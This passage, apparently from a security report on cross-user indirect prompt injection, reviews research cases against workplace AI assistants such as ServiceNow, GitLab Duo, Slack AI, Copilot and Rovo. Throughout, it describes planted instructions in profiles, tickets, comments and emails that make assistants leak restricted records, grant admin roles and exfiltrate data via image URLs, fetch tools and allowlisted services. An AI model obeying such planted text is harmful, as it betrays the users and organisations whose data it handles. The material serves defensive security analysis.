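Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting any document that contained nearly all the words of the question. The rule removed the planted copies of full questions, but in the short-question collection it also cut the ranking quality of ordinary searches from 0.267 to 0.134 on a standard 0-to-1 scale. It would probably also harm searches of a staff directory, where the right answer to a search for "project leadership" is often a profile that contains both words.

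Real products use more signals than this example does. Microsoft says Copilot's index can search billions of vectors, but it also lists keyword matching, personalisation and social matching among the ways Copilot finds data. So Mallory's profile might rank differently for Ruth than for a manager who works with Mallory.

### Why profile fields suit the attack

Many employees can edit part of their own profile. According to Microsoft, a Microsoft 365 profile combines the organisation's data, information that software has inferred, and the user's edits, which can include the "about me" text. Copilot draws on this profile when people look the user up. Administrators choose whether to allow the edits, and they can fill in these fields centrally instead.

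Google gives administrators a similar choice. According to *Allow Directory users to change their profile and photo*, they can let users change details such as their name, pronouns and work location, but only an administrator can change a phone number. Administrators can also extend this to guests if the organisation allows guest accounts. None of the fields Google lists is meant for a long introduction, so someone planting instructions has less room than in the "about me" field.

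A planter can also count on privileged people to read profiles, because administrators routinely set up accounts and check who needs access. An assistant that summarises staff records is useful for both tasks. Other software may also read the profile. Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills* describes a service that uses profile information to generate AI-based skill profiles and gives an organisation's leaders insights into employees' skills.

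Profile text also lasts. An employee may write an introduction in their first week and leave it alone for years, and colleagues have little reason to edit it. Each new reading gives the attack another chance. If the chance of success is *p* each time, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* readings is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2% (an invented figure) and the review runs weekly for 50 weeks, *P* is about 64%. The true figure would usually be lower because the readings are not fully independent, and a model that ignores the text one week is likely to ignore it the next. But companies replace models and add tools, so text that did nothing in January may work in June on an assistant that has just gained access to files.

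Finally, developers tend to treat profiles as the system's own data. The software fetches a profile from an official directory, where an employee's introduction appears beside a job title from the personnel department. Microsoft 365 labels profile data by source, but one label covers both data that an organisation synchronises through SharePoint and edits that employees make in the profile editor, including edits to "about me". A developer who relied on that label alone couldn't tell Mallory's text from her employer's.

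The same mistake makes stored cross-site scripting possible. Strobes' *CVE 2026 34989* describes a web application that ran code saved as a user's profile name when an administrator opened an affected page. This could give the attacker full control of the administrator's account.

### Evidence that profile text reaches models

In April 2025, NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* reported that the chatbot had addressed some people by names they had never told it. The user who started the OpenAI forum thread *Stop using my personal name* complained that the name from their billing account had begun to appear in code and documents ChatGPT wrote. Neither report showed how ChatGPT got the name, and the forum user had its memory feature on, which could be another explanation.

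In August 2025, according to Cyber Security News' *New Prompt Insertion Attack*, the researcher LLMSherpa replaced the name on an OpenAI account with an instruction to reveal the system prompt whenever the user asked for bananas. ChatGPT then did so. The article explains that OpenAI had placed the account name inside the system prompt. This shows that text from a profile field can reach the most trusted part of a model's input and that the model may follow it there. It doesn't show an attack on another user, because LLMSherpa used their own account throughout and obtained OpenAI's system prompt, not someone else's files.

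Cyber Security News reports researchers' warning that this method is almost impossible to defend against, which seems too pessimistic for names. A developer can limit a name's length and reject anything that reads like a sentence, or leave the name out of the system prompt. An "about me" field is harder to protect because it is meant to contain sentences.

Praetorian's April 2026 report *Bypassing LLM Supervisor Agents Through Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a customer-service assistant that followed instructions in a profile field. The security testers used their own profile and session, so the test does not show misuse of another user's rights.

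The LinkedIn cases do involve a second person. In May 2026, the software developer tmuxvim posted on X about adding a request to their LinkedIn biography that AI tools address them as a lord and write in the English of about the year 900. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* reproduces the result, a recruiter's message that begins "My Lord Arthur" and continues in imitation Old English. In one reader's translation, it is a fairly normal pitch for a technology company. The recruiter is unlikely to have written it by hand.

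Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, had already tried something similar. Blaze Media's *Call me lord, send me flan* (2026) dates his attempt to the previous October. In his profile, he asked language models to include a recipe for flan in any message to him, and a recruiter sent him an email with a list of ingredients and nine steps. Mattis said in The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works* that the recruiter had admitted the email was real and had probably collected his address from somewhere other than LinkedIn. If so, his text took effect outside LinkedIn, in whatever software the recruiter used to write emails.

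Both stories rest on screenshots that the profile owners posted. People rarely post about a recruiter who ignored their biography, so the cases can't show how often the trick works.

The recruiting cases show several parts of Mallory's chain working outside a laboratory. Someone edited their own profile, another person's software read it, a model followed the planted request, and the result came back to the person who planted it. Getting the result back took no extra effort, because recruiting tools write to the people whose profiles they read. But the planters did not obtain a protected file, or anything else that only the recruiters could read. The tools were going to send messages anyway, and the planted requests changed only the content of those messages.

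Blaze Media also relays a warning from Dev.to, a website for programmers, that someone could plant an instruction in a profile to make a recruiter's tool forward its last 50 candidate evaluations. The attacker would get confidential data through the recruiter's access, but the warning describes a possible attack rather than a reported one.

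## Documented cases between users of the same system

The LinkedIn case exposed no data that only the recruiters could read. In tests on workplace software, including ServiceNow, GitLab, Jira and Slack, security researchers planted text from an account with limited permissions and obtained records that the account couldn't open.

### A help-desk ticket and two agents

Many companies run their help desks on ServiceNow, whose AI agents are called Now Assist. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack on these agents. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, gave an administrator access to two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One could read and summarise incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update tickets and related records.

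Costello then set up an ordinary user who could create tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed ticket INC0000002. In its description, he asked any agent reading it to copy the description of INC0000001, a ticket the user had no permission to open, into INC0000002 before finishing its own task, and to find a different agent for any step it couldn't perform itself.

The administrator set the first agent to work on INC0000002, a new ticket owned by an ordinary user. The agent read the ticket's description and called on the second agent, which opened the restricted ticket and copied its contents into INC0000002, where the ordinary user could read them. Both agents had the administrator's rights, which is the default in Now Assist. AppOmni calls this kind of indirect injection second-order prompt injection.

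The first agent found the second through a feature called agent discovery. When an agent can't complete a task alone, a background program looks for a more suitable one and passes the task on. It considers only agents that are on the same team and marked as discoverable, and the underlying model has to support the feature. The default setup met all three conditions. Both models that customers could choose supported discovery, and when a company published agents to the same chat channel, ServiceNow automatically grouped them into a team and marked them discoverable. According to AppOmni, customers often didn't realise that their agents had been grouped.

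With discovery switched on, the attacker could reach the tools of every discoverable agent on the team. An administrator who checked only the summarising agent would have seen little risk, because that agent had no tool for editing records.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. Costello doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the test shows that the protection can fail but not how often.

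In other tests, more complex text led an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role. This is worse than a copied ticket because the attacker can then open restricted records directly, without further planted text or a victim. Costello also got agents to email the contents of records to an outside address where the ServiceNow system could send email.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and revised its documentation to explain the risk. Costello similarly told The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. This is a reasonable view of each feature alone, since a company that buys agents for help-desk work will want them to share tasks. But it describes the combination poorly, because customers would not want the author of a ticket to choose what an administrator's agents do next.

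The attack succeeds only if the agents' tools run without the administrator approving each action. AppOmni does not say how many companies allow this, so it is hard to tell how exposed a typical customer was. It advises companies to require approval for powerful tools and to put agents with different duties on separate teams. It also sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack.

AppOmni found a second problem in ServiceNow's AI software at around the same time, and the two are easy to confuse. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* covers both. The second, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420, let someone with no account impersonate a legitimate user. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the impersonation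 flaw before then, but that statement does not cover whether anyone has used planted tickets.

### Comments and tickets from outside the team

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and track bugs and planned work in records called issues. A team can make its project public but keep some issues, and some comments on public issues, private. Other GitLab users can comment on the public issues.

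joaxcar (2024), in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*, reported two attacks that turn such a comment against GitLab's assistant. In the first, a team member has left a confidential comment on a public issue, and the attacker adds an ordinary comment below it. The victim asks Duo Chat about the issue, so Duo reads both. The attacker's comment asks Duo to put any secrets it has found into a web link with a harmless label. If the victim clicks the link, the secret reaches the attacker's website as part of the address.

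The second attack targets a private issue that the attacker can't open, in a different project. The attacker writes a comment telling Duo to put the issue's contents in the link. In joaxcar's test, the link contained the issue's full description, including an administrator's access token, which works like a password. The victim had to ask two questions before the link appeared, though joaxcar thought splitting the text over two comments would probably avoid this.

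These attempts worked about one time in three. If three people ask about the same public issue independently, the chance that at least one of them gets the link is about 70%, though the victim still has to click it.

joaxcar expected the injection itself to be hard to fix and suggested that GitLab deal with the link instead, for example by showing only links to approved sites or by warning users before they leave GitLab. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. It became public as CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025, eleven months after the report. The record kept by CIRCL gives it a medium severity of 6.4 out of 10, partly because the attack is complex and needs the victim's help.

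*Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) describes a later attack on GitLab that needed no click. It used a merge request, the page where programmers discuss a proposed code change. These discussions often link to confidential issues, which is normally safe because an outsider who sees the link can't open the issue or learn its title. The attacker added a comment asking Duo to look up any linked issues and mention their titles in its review, and used a formatting trick to hide everything except a short greeting. When a team member asked Duo for a review, Duo publicly posted one that included the confidential title.

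rogerace also checked what happened without the planted comment. In numerous tests, Duo would at most remind readers to look at the linked issue, and it never fetched the title. So the comment did cause the leak. The gain was small, though, and rogerace rated the loss of confidentiality as low. GitLab had previously closed a report from rogerace about the hidden text as merely informative, which rogerace considered fair, because at the time it only made part of a comment invisible to people.

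GitLab has since fixed a flaw that fits this description. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* ranks it as the most serious flaw fixed in that security release and says it affected paid versions from 17.9 onwards. Injected instructions may also appear outside comments. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo* found that Duo responded to instructions in source code, and the company then tested commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each change.

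Help desks that serve the public accept text from an even wider group. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes Cato Networks' attack on Atlassian's Jira Service Management. In the test, a support engineer used an assistant such as Anthropic's Claude, connected to Jira through MCP, a standard way to link models to other software. When the engineer asked it to process a customer's ticket, the assistant followed instructions planted in the ticket, collected internal data that the customer should not have seen, and wrote the data into the ticket.

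The customer had no access to the MCP connection and didn't need any. Waizel and colleagues write that attackers can gain privileged access "without ever authenticating". That may be true of planting the text, but an attacker has to authenticate to read the ticket afterwards and collect the data. Their written account doesn't say which internal data they obtained or how often the attack worked.

They also outline a second attack, which they did not carry out. An intruder takes over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request containing instructions for the assistant to comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake internal page. Employees who follow the link get malware on their computers. The attacker gains no data directly from the assistant, but uses the victim's permission to comment to reach people who would distrust the same link in a stranger's email.

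Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* included no response from Atlassian. In a general note to customers that doesn't mention Cato's test, Atlassian warns that planted text can trick a model. It advises customers to give assistants as little access as possible, have people approve changes, and log what the assistant does. It also calls the use of such assistants with its products "a customer-elected action". Responsibility is awkwardly divided because Atlassian runs the help desk, another company supplies the model, and the customer decides to connect the two, so a patch from any one of them may not be enough.

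### Messages and documents found by search

When an assistant searches a whole workplace, the victim can ask about something unrelated and never see the record that contains the planted text. A support engineer, by contrast, chooses which ticket to open.

The best-known early example, from August 2024, involves the workplace messaging service Slack. Slack AI answered questions by searching a user's private channels together with all the public channels in the workspace, including ones the user had never joined. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the victim has stored an API key, a password that lets one program use another, in a private channel. The attacker is an ordinary member of the workspace who can't see that channel. They create a public channel with nobody else in it and post one message there, mentioning a key for the same service as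 the victim's and asking Slack AI to include the real key in a link.

When the victim asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both messages. Slack AI replies with what looks like an error message and a link to sign in again. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's website. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or where the victim keeps it, only to have some idea of what the victim will ask for.

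Slack AI is supposed to list the messages that contributed to an answer. In this test it listed only the victim's private message, and the planted one didn't appear on the first page of search results either, so a suspicious victim would have had little evidence of the attack. In a second test, where the planted text produced a phishing link in a summary of a manager's messages, Slack AI did list the planted message, so its citations seem to have been inconsistent.

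PromptArmor reported the attack to Slack on 14 August. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because the information in the video came from a public channel, which every member may search. Slack called this "intended behavior". It seems to have considered only the planted message, which was public, and overlooked the private key that ended up in the link. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) released a patch the same day. Slack said the attack was possible only "under very limited and specific circumstances", which slightly understates the risk, since the attacker needed only an ordinary account and the victim only had to ask for a password and click a link.

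On the day of PromptArmor's first report, Slack AI also began to search uploaded files. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, but thought it highly likely that instructions in a PDF would work too. If so, an attacker wouldn't need a Slack account, because an employee might download the PDF and upload it to Slack without noticing the instructions hidden in it.

Noma Security later found an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise that required no click, which it named GeminiJack. According to Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, the attacker shares a normal-looking document containing hidden instructions with someone in the company. When an employee asks the assistant for something routine, such as the company's budgets, its search retrieves the document. The assistant then follows the instructions, searches the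 employee's email, calendar and files, and puts the results into an image request that sends them to the attacker.

Security Affairs says that a single injection could expose years of emails and entire document collections. This better describes what the assistant could search than what one attack would extract. An image URL can hold far less text than that, so an attacker would probably get only selected passages unless the assistant made very many requests.

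The attacker could also use a calendar invitation or an email, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. GeminiJack is therefore cross-user only when the attacker is a colleague rather than a stranger. Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, and Google has patched it. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google platform that companies use to build their own search tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

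Cross-user injection can also happen between people who don't work together. Anyone who sends a bank transfer can write a short description, which appears in the recipient's account. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how the researchers sent €0.02 with planted text in the description to a test target at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant to show recent transactions, the text turned the answer into a personalised phishing message. The sender got no data directly, but could address the victim through the bank's own app, where a false warning is much more believable than in an email. Bunq worked with the researchers' company, Blue41, to secure the assistant.

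### SQLBot and a missing permission check

The planters in the ServiceNow, GitLab and Slack tests wrote only where the system allowed them to, unlike in the SQLBot case. SQLBot lets people question a database in ordinary language and uses a model to write the SQL commands. It also stores a list of terminology to help the model interpret questions, and adds entries from that list to the system prompt.

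NVD's *CVE-2026-32622 Detail*, published in March 2026 in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the attack to three faults:

1. SQLBot didn't check whether a user had permission to upload terminology in an Excel file, so anyone who could sign in could do it.
2. It stored the descriptions of terms without removing dangerous content.
3. It placed them in the system prompt without marking them off from the developer's instructions.

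Together, these vulnerabilities let an attacker make the model write database commands that run programs on the server. The developers fixed them in version 1.6.0.

The first fault, SQLBot's failure to check who is uploading, is common and has a standard fix. Adding the check stops most users from planting text. The same fix wouldn't have helped ServiceNow's customers, because the user in Costello's test was supposed to be able to create tickets. If SQLBot's makers had added only this check, users allowed to edit the terminology could still have planted text in it.

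SQLBot also fits the cross-user definition imperfectly. GitHub scored the flaw 8.6 out of 10 and recorded that exploiting it requires no action by another user, so an attacker could presumably upload the text and then ask the question that triggers it. The attacker gains the rights of the database's own account rather than a colleague's, which makes this closer to the service-account variant. GitHub's labels for the flaw include missing authorisation and command injection but not CWE-1427, so an analyst who searched only for CWE-1427 would miss it, even though NVD describes it as stored prompt injection.

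A later SQLBot flaw required no planted record. According to Intruder, in version 1.7.0 and earlier, a signed-in attacker could type a malicious question into the chat, and SQLBot would run whatever SQL the model wrote without checking it. The repair to the terminology list had evidently left this more basic problem in place. The makers fixed it in version 1.7.1.

### Evidence of attacks on real victims

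These were all demonstrations by researchers. In the GitLab and ServiceNow tests, the researchers set up both the attacker's and the victim's accounts. The demonstrations show that an attack was possible on a particular product at a particular time, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone has tried one on a real colleague.

The day after its patch, Slack said it had "no evidence at this time" of unauthorised access to customer data. For GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation, according to the record at CIRCL. But CISA made that entry within hours of the flaw's publication, so attackers who learned of it from the announcement had barely had time to act.

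*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for the technique. Two months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails in circulation that were designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. The technique is therefore in real use, but in these cases by outsiders rather than by users of the same system.

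Other incidents involve AI tools, or data that crossed between customers, but they shouldn't be counted here without further evidence. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves who took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026 used an internal AI tool, along with a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool. An intruder already inside a company can misuse such a tool directly, so its use doesn't show that anyone planted text in a shared record. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana disclosed that a bug in its MCP server had exposed customers' data to other organisations, and Infosecurity Magazine's account of the bug doesn't mention planted instructions.

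None of these accounts identifies a victim whose assistant a fellow user turned against them to obtain protected data. The LinkedIn biographies come closest.

The lack of a named victim is weaker evidence of safety here than for most kinds of attack, because these attacks can look like normal activity. A stolen password may show up as a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, but in Costello's test an administrator's agent read one ticket and edited another, as these agents routinely do. Costello thinks companies can spot these attacks fairly quickly by comparing the original task with the tools the agent used. An agent that edits records when asked for a summary should stand out, but only if the company keeps detailed logs and checks them. For a case to become public, the company would also have to trace the cause to a particular ticket and choose to disclose it.

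### The cases side by side

The planter's rights in this table are those the attack required. The researchers sometimes had more.

| Product | Planter's rights | Carrier | Victim's action | Gain | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Create tickets and read their own | Ticket description | Has an agent process the ticket | Text of a restricted ticket; in other tests, the administrator role | Called it intended; revised documentation |
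| GitLab Duo Chat | Comment on a public issue | Comment | Asks about the issue and clicks a link | Text of a private issue | Patch |
| GitLab Duo review | Comment on a public merge request | Hidden comment | Asks for a review | Title of a confidential issue | Patch for a flaw that fits the description |
| Jira Service Management | Submit a ticket and read it | Support ticket | Has an assistant process the ticket | Internal help-desk data | General advice to customers |
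| Slack AI | Post in a public channel | Message | Asks for a key and clicks a link | Key from a private channel | Called the search behaviour intended; then a patch |
| Gemini Enterprise | Share a document or send an email or invitation | Document, email or invitation | Makes a routine search | Emails, calendar entries and documents | Patch |
| Bunq | Send a bank transfer | Transfer description | Asks about recent transactions | Phishing message inside the bank's app | Worked with the researchers on a fix |
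| SQLBot | Sign in | Terminology entry | None needed | Ability to run programs on the server | Patch |

The attackers needed very different amounts of information. Costello's text named a ticket by its number, which an outsider could probably guess if the help desk numbers its tickets in order. joaxcar needed the address of a private issue in a private project, which is harder to get. In rogerace's attack, the team had already posted the link. The PromptArmor attacker only had to guess that somebody would ask for a certain key, and an attacker using GeminiJack could name a broad subject and let the assistant find the documents. When an assistant can search everything its user may read, the attacker doesn't need to find out where the secrets are.

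## How the stolen data leaves

To collect a secret that the assistant has found, the planter needs an exfiltration path, and one exists only if

*W* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅

Here *W* is the set of places the assistant's output can reach, directly or through other software that processes it, and *R* is the set of places the planter can read. The condition is that the two sets must overlap. A stranger can read their own mailbox and web server logs, but little else that matters. A colleague can also read everything their work account can open.

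Researchers have mostly studied attacks by strangers, or attacks through files that a victim downloads and gives to the assistant. The only part of those attacks that applies to cross-user injection is the way the data leaves. It should work just as well there, because a web server logs a request the same way no matter who planted the text that caused it.

### Images and other content that loads by itself

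A web address can carry data as well as a location. Whatever follows the site's name goes to that site's server, which normally logs it. Suppose an assistant's answer includes a picture whose address ends in a password. The victim's browser requests the picture as soon as the answer appears, which sends the password to the server. The server doesn't need to return a picture, so the victim sees a broken image at most.

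Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes as Embrace The Red, reported this problem in Bing's chatbot in 2023. Microsoft fixed it, and the makers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT soon made similar repairs. His *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* still ranks it among the most common security flaws in AI applications.

Developers usually respond by removing outside links and images from answers, or by giving the browser a list of approved sites and telling it to load images from nowhere else. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot listed as CVE-2025-32711, got past both measures. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how his team at Aim Labs did it:

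1. An outsider emailed an employee. The instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection filter let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question, and its search returned the email. The email was long and had sections on several personnel topics, which made it match more questions.
3. Copilot put the most sensitive information in its context window into an image address. Microsoft's software stripped out ordinary outside images, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
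4. The browser could load images only from approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any outside address that it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

The researchers reached the Teams version in stages. In the earliest version, the victim had to click a link, and in a later one, the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The Teams version required neither step. The email also included an instruction to its reader never to mention it, so Copilot did not list the email among the sources for its answer.

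Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft completed its fix in May, a month before anyone published the details (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world attack of its kind. This is fair in that the attack targeted a real product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it on a customer.

The protection an approved list gives depends on which sites are on it, and Rehberger found that Copilot's lists also varied with the Microsoft product in which it was running. He then examined a feature that displays small web pages inside the chat. It removed images but still loaded fonts, which had looser rules. In his demonstration, the victim opens a shared Word document and types "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot searches the victim's mailbox for an email containing a code, then displays a page whose font address contains the text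 of that email. This is closer to a cross-user attack than EchoLeak is, since colleagues normally share Word documents. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on 5 March 2026.

On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) classes all three as zero-click, meaning the victim does nothing except use Copilot normally. Each begins with an email from an outsider, which the victim doesn't need to open. The table follows *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

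| What carried the data | What sent it out | Identifier | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in Copilot's answer | Microsoft's Bing service, which fetched the image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| Link inside a document that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing of the document | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Python code that Copilot ran | Copilot's code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

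The Bing attack repeats EchoLeak's last step but sends the data through a different trusted service. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the document attack, Microsoft's servers sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. A victim who became suspicious and closed the chat would not have stopped it.

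The third attack sent data straight to an outside server from the sandbox where Copilot runs Python code, without relying on displayed content. Microsoft's documentation describes this isolated environment as having no network traffic in or out, but the researchers broke the isolation. The flaw has a severity of 8.6 out of 10, raised from an initial 7.4.

Cato knew of no affected customers. Its researchers had AI agents write the test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, which suggests that searching for such outlets is starting to take less work. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. Microsoft closed each outlet that researchers reported. But Copilot has since gained the ability to create files and run code, and each ability gave attackers another way to send data out using planted text.

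### How much fits in a web address

A web address can carry only a small amount of data. For example, an attacker might want a text file of 30,000 characters, about 5,000 words of English, when the software accepts addresses of up to 1,500 characters.

Letters, digits and a few punctuation marks can go into an address unchanged. Most other characters, including spaces, take up three characters each once encoded. The number of addresses needed is

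*N* = *L*(1 + 2*q*) / (*A* − *h*), rounded up

where *L* is the length of the file, *q* the share of its characters that need encoding, *A* the maximum length of an address, and *h* the part of each address taken up by the site's name and a sequence number. If a fifth of the characters need encoding and *h* is 100, then

*N* = 30,000 × 1.4 / 1,400 = 30

The assistant would have to produce 30 images or make 30 requests, and copy 42,000 characters without a serious mistake. Text in other alphabets is longer when encoded. A Russian letter usually becomes six characters, so a Russian file of the same length, in which spaces and punctuation also make up a fifth of the characters, would need 116 addresses.

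A 20-character password, by contrast, fits in one address with plenty of room to spare.

### Tools that open web addresses

Some assistants have a tool for opening web pages. Requests made with this tool come from the assistant's software instead of the victim's browser, so nothing has to appear on the screen, and the browser's list of approved sites doesn't apply.

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for Jira and the wiki Confluence. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described a victim who uploads a guide to managing a backlog of work, unaware that it contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the end of an attacker's web address and opens that address. The attacker then reads the tickets and documents in their server's log. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and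 a victim who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested changes to the tickets.

The attack still worked after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web, but Rovo could still use its tool for opening search results, which would open any address, including one Rovo had just written. An administrator who saw "web search" switched off would reasonably have concluded that Rovo couldn't contact outside sites.

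PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number, then sent nothing further in more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. Rovo also displayed outside images, so removing the tool alone would not have stopped data from leaving. PromptArmor says the hidden text could also have been in a support ticket, which would let a help-desk customer send data out the same way without persuading anyone to upload a file.

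Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often such requests go out and how visible they are to the user. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a tool for making web requests and put a secret in its context window. The user's request was always to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server, and the researchers varied three things:

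- The instruction was in the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link.
- The agent reached the page directly or through a series of redirects.
- The instruction asked for the whole secret in one request, or for four pieces in separate requests.

That gives 16 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 30 times. A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw a normal-looking answer, so a safety check of the answers alone would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

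Asking for the whole secret succeeded in 238 of 240 runs. Asking for pieces succeeded in 185 of 240, including runs where only some of the pieces arrived. An attacker might still prefer pieces, because a filter that looks for a complete password won't catch four characters of one. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 97% of runs that asked for the whole secret and in 26% of those that asked for pieces. The study reports a lower figure, 16%, for the first three requests combined, which can't be right because a leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three. Splitting the secret probably makes it harder to spot, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

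The conditions favoured the attacker because the model was small, the secret was already in its context window, and the system prompt explained little more than how to use the tool. The 88% success rate is therefore a poor guide to current products. The 95% figure probably applies better to them, since users of any model learn about a tool call only if the software displays it or the model's reply mentions it.

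In 2025 the security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to a mailbox that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent could read, and the agent passed private messages to an outside server. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data*. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a hidden connection from ChatGPT's code sandbox to the internet, through which a single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files.

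### Messages, clicks and forwarded summaries

An assistant that can send email can also email stolen data to an attacker, so developers often make it ask the user before sending. Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks in Microsoft 365, asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. But in May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork sends messages to its own user without asking, and that the user has no setting to change this.

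The exception is risky even though only the user receives the message, because the message can contain external images, which Outlook or Teams may load when the user opens it. In the test, the planted text made Cowork send the user a summary of their week with images whose addresses carried stolen data. The data left when the user opened the message.

Those addresses didn't contain the text of any file. Cowork can obtain pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone with the link download the file without signing in. The link is short no matter how large the file is, so the calculation about 30 addresses doesn't apply to a planter who gets one.

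The planted text took up five lines of an 81-line "skill", a file that teaches the agent how to do a task. All five trials succeeded, but an attack that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in twenty. The test also used a skill that the victim had installed, which an agent has good reason to follow, whereas it has no reason to follow instructions in a colleague's profile. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how often a planted profile would work. They do show that data could leave by this route once an agent had accepted the instructions.

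PromptArmor ran the attack with Cowork choosing automatically between two Claude models, and again with Cowork set to the stronger one, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them.

PromptArmor treats this as a design risk, with no single faulty component for Microsoft to patch. Administrators can block downloads from a SharePoint site, which makes the links useless. But users then can't print the site's files or open them in Word and Excel, which many companies would not accept.

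Some attacks require the victim to click a link rather than just open a message. In the attacks on Slack AI and GitLab Duo Chat, the link contained the secret, and clicking it sent the secret out. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot that could take emails, meeting details and sign-in confirmation codes. According to Antipov, this attack sent data out through Bing, and the later ReLeak attack did much the same without needing a click.

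A victim can also deliver the data during ordinary work, as Alice did when she sent Bob a draft containing confidential revenue figures. Instead of asking for a file, Mallory could use her profile text to ask the assistant to include everyone's starting salary, which only administrators can see, in its summary of new staff for Ruth. If Ruth then forwards the summary to the new joiners as a welcome note, Mallory receives the salaries as one of them.

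This takes some luck, because Ruth has to forward the text without reading it closely. An attacker can improve the odds by planting the injection in a record whose summary normally goes back to its author, such as a support ticket.

### Uploads to a permitted service

A list of permitted destinations blocks the simplest web requests. Lan and colleagues found that such a list stopped every attempt in 30 further runs, while the secret still leaked in 20 of 30 runs with a warning in the system prompt. The attacker's site in that test was not on the list, but many permitted sites let anyone open an account, including an attacker.

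Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a case of this. Anthropic's Claude can run code in an environment that, by default, can contact only a short list of sites, mainly for downloading software. Rehberger noticed that the list included api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's own services. One of these, the Files API, stores files that customers upload. Rehberger planted text that gave Claude an API key for his own account and got it to upload the victim's data there, where he could download it.

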